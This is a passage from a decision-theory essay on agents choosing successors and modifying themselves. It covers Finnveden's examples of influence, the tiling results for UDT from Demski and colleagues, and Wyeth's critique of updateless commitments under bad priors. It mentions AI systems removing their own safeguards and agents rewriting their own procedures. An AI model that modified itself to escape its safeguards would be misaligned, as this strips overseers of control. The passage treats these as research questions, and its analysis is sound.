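Now suppose each influence is either complete or absent, with equal probability, and that an agent can pay $0.10 to find out which is true of one of them. Alice could investigate her influence on Bob or Carol's influence on her:

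| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected receipts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send money to Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Send it only if Alice influences Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | +$0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol influences Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | +$0.90 |

If Alice checks her influence on Bob, her policy is evidence that Bob will check his influence on Carol. He will then send Alice nothing half the time, even if she influences him. If she checks Carol's influence on her instead, the corresponding policy for Bob is to check Alice's influence on him. He will then send the money in every case where her choice is evidence about his. Alice avoids half her payments without reducing the amount she can expect to receive.

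A parent that leaves the decision to its successor therefore wants it to investigate which agents' choices were evidence about the parent's choices. Correlations between the successor's choices and those of others are irrelevant, just as they were when Alice deployed the defector. Finnveden finds it strange that an agent would have so little interest in whom it can influence. Symmetrical cases partly reassure him. In these cases, influence runs equally both ways, and an agent accepts a small loss to get evidence about whether cooperation is worthwhile, as common sense would suggest.

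The successor also has to ignore some of what it knows. If it takes its parent's choice as given, Carol's choice can't change the probability of the parent's choice, so Carol's influence appears to be zero. Every successor knows something about its parent's choice, since the successor exists because of that choice. Finnveden shows that, under the no-prediction assumption, evidence that isn't an effect of the parent's choice leaves the expected influence unchanged. In the example, learning the answer about Carol's influence changes the estimate from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, which still averages 0.5.

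This assumption is harder to satisfy if the agents don't know their own procedures. In a constructed example, Alice and Carol each run EDT or CDT with equal probability. EDT agents cooperate and CDT agents defect. The two share a procedure with probability 0.5, and otherwise their procedures are independent. Alice cooperates with probability 0.75 if Carol cooperates and 0.25 if Carol defects, so Carol's influence is 0.5. A report on whether they share a procedure changes this to 1 or 0, as before. But a report of which procedure Alice runs settles whether she cooperates, so Carol's influence drops to 0 either way. Alice's successor should therefore find out whether Alice ran the same procedure as Carol, without using information about which procedure Alice ran.

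An EDT agent that can't choose its successor's procedure has less reason to collect evidence about correlations. Its later self will run EDT and act on that later self's correlations. The agent therefore gains only if the evidence bears both on whom it should help now and on whom its later self will want to help.

### Designs with no wish to change

Some researchers think a good decision theory should never give an agent a reason to replace it. Demski and colleagues say that one stage of an agent trusts a later stage if the earlier stage wouldn't prefer to modify the later one. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier stages trust later ones to keep those properties, so the properties repeat over time like tiles on a floor. CDT doesn't tile in Newcomb's problem. Demski and colleagues consider tiling a condition of rationality, because a theory that recommends switching to another theory is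 in some sense inconsistent. They also want to make sure powerful AI systems don't remove their own safeguards.

UDT provably tiles under certain assumptions. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses a whole policy at once. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, there is another that produces the same outward behavior without the rewrite. For example, a robot that would rewire its circuits with a soldering iron could instead pretend to do so, then act as the rewired robot would have acted. If the robot's reward depends only on its outward behavior, the two policies are equally good, so the robot never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

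Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result, because an agent that has already chosen everything has no later decisions to trust. They turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses one act at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent presses a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability p to pressing red on the other occasion, the expected payoff is 5p dollars for red and 10(1 − p) dollars for green. An agent that puts p above 2/3 therefore presses red, and would benefit from becoming a UDT 1.1 agent.

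If we assume away such failures, UDT 1.0 can tile as well. The proof compares rewriting a later choice with leaving it alone. Forcing the later self to take a certain act can't be better than having it take the best act, and UDT 1.0 selects the best act anyway. To rely on this, the agent has to be certain of its own procedure:

P(my act in situation o = the act a with the highest E[U | I do a in o]) = 1

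Even without knowing what it will do, the agent must be sure that UDT 1.0 will determine its action. An agent that doesn't know its decision procedure fails this condition even if it does run UDT.

In a constructed example, an agent expects to face counterfactual mugging tomorrow. It runs UDT but assigns that only 0.9 probability, and assigns 0.1 to running CDT. It therefore expects to gain 0.9 × $4,950 = $4,455. A rewrite that made it certain to pay would raise this to $4,950, so the agent would spend up to $495 on it, even though the rewrite wouldn't change anything it does, since it already runs UDT. A reliable printout of its procedure would also remove the wish to modify itself.

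The proof has other limits, most of which Demski and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only rewrites that change a single later choice. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice, like a chess player who knows how good their next move will be before finding it. Finally, it assumes that the world rewards only outward behavior, so it doesn't apply when an agent's type itself affects the reward, as with the predictor that pays agents for running EDT.

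### Committing before learning

UDT agents don't need to modify themselves because they already act on every commitment they would have wanted to make. Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that acting this way is dangerous if they start from bad beliefs. Unlike an agent that updates on evidence, an updateless agent may never recover from a bad prior because it keeps using that prior to evaluate its policies. If it is also updateless about logic, it could follow a foolish policy forever because of one mathematical mistake.

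In a constructed example, an agent starts with a 50% probability of being in world A and 50% of being in world B. In world A, a predictor pays $100 a day to any agent that would give away $10 a day in world B. By the agent's prior, this policy is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 a day. The agent then finds conclusive evidence that it is in world B. A UDT agent gives away $10 every day from then on, while an EDT agent stops. But suppose a more sensible prior would have given world A a probability of only 1%. By that prior, the policy was worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = −$8.90 a day from the start. The UDT agent will not correct this mistake whatever evidence it finds in world B, because it still calculates the policy's value with its original probabilities.

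In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that updateless agents don't have to avoid learning, because they can learn anything and respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, but replies that the earlier self still has to decide which later acts should depend on which information. It decides using its prior, and agents with different priors may commit to policies that clash.

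Demski and colleagues illustrate when a UDT agent does use its evidence. In a version of counterfactual mugging with $10 to pay and $100 to win, the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some sample tosses. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, a UDT agent uses them to estimate the bias and pays if its estimated probability of tails is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the samples the agent might have seen, the agent ignores the sample and pays.

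This answers part of Wyeth's objection, since a UDT agent learns normally when the payoffs in other possible worlds don't depend on what it does in this one. But it doesn't help the agent that gives away $10 a day, because the payoff in world A does depend on what the agent does in this world. Demski and colleagues accept that an agent with limited computing power could begin with almost arbitrary beliefs, and offer only conjectures about how UDT could cope with them.

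Wyeth prefers an agent that uses EDT to choose its policy based on everything it currently knows, which is roughly son-of-EDT. Such an agent commits to a policy only after it has learned the basic facts about its world. Someone building an agent has a further reason to like this design, because they already know a good deal about the actual world and wouldn't want the agent to make sacrifices for worlds they know aren't real.

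Son-of-EDT can make the same mistake as UDT if it is free to rewrite itself as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth answers that no decision theory makes it safe to let a new agent modify itself unless someone can undo the damage. Wyeth also concedes that EDT doesn't tile, so it could lead to a series of increasingly obscure modifications. A supporter of tiling would add that the last agent isn't guaranteed to have the properties we wanted in the first. But a UDT agent that starts with a bad prior will preserve that prior's effects as reliably as it preserves anything else.

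A commenter under Soto's essay proposes a compromise in which agents keep commitments about what they observe but learn from what they calculate. This would suit an agent that has its own code but hasn't yet worked out which procedure the code implements, since the agent could use the answer once it found it. Soto objects that the line between observation and calculation isn't sharp, and that other agents might exploit those that learn from their calculations.

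The argument for learning first is stronger for an agent that doesn't know its own decision procedure. The proof of tiling for UDT 1.0 doesn't apply, because this agent isn't certain of its procedure. And as Demski and colleagues point out, no agent can fully learn from experience how good a permanent modification is, because some consequences always lie in the future. An agent should therefore be more cautious about permanent changes than reversible ones.

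### When to modify, learn or do nothing

An agent should modify itself immediately if waiting would destroy the benefit. Finnveden describes Alice and Bob, who each have a 50% chance of gaining power and could agree that whoever gains it will help the other. Suppose, for illustration, that exactly one of them will gain power, and that when one helps, the helper loses 2 and the other gains 5. If they bind themselves now, each has an expected gain of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Once Alice learns that she is the one with power, she has nothing to gain from the agreement. Similarly, an agent that expects counterfactual mugging has to bind itself before the coin lands. An agent in this position doesn't need to learn its type first if the modification would be a net benefit whatever its type.

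An agent that can wait should usually learn more before modifying itself if the modification is expensive or permanent and the information could change its decision. But an agent that doubts it would act on what it learned, like the one that considered paying to learn its type, may do better to bind itself immediately.

The agent should leave its procedure alone if the relevant predictions already exist and don't depend on what it does now. CDT agents do this without difficulty. An EDT agent can test a change by asking whether it would benefit if someone else made the change without its involvement. If an outsider had replaced the agent with a one-boxer after the predictor read its code, the box would contain the same amount and the agent would lose $1,000, so the only reason to make the change itself is that doing so would be evidence that the box is full. The smoke-lovers pass the test,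 since they would gain 10 units if the factory installed CDT in every robot. A committed evidentialist can reject the test because the test ignores the evidence that the agent's own decision provides. An EDT agent may therefore choose the one-boxing successor, even if its world-model gives a high probability to its running CDT.
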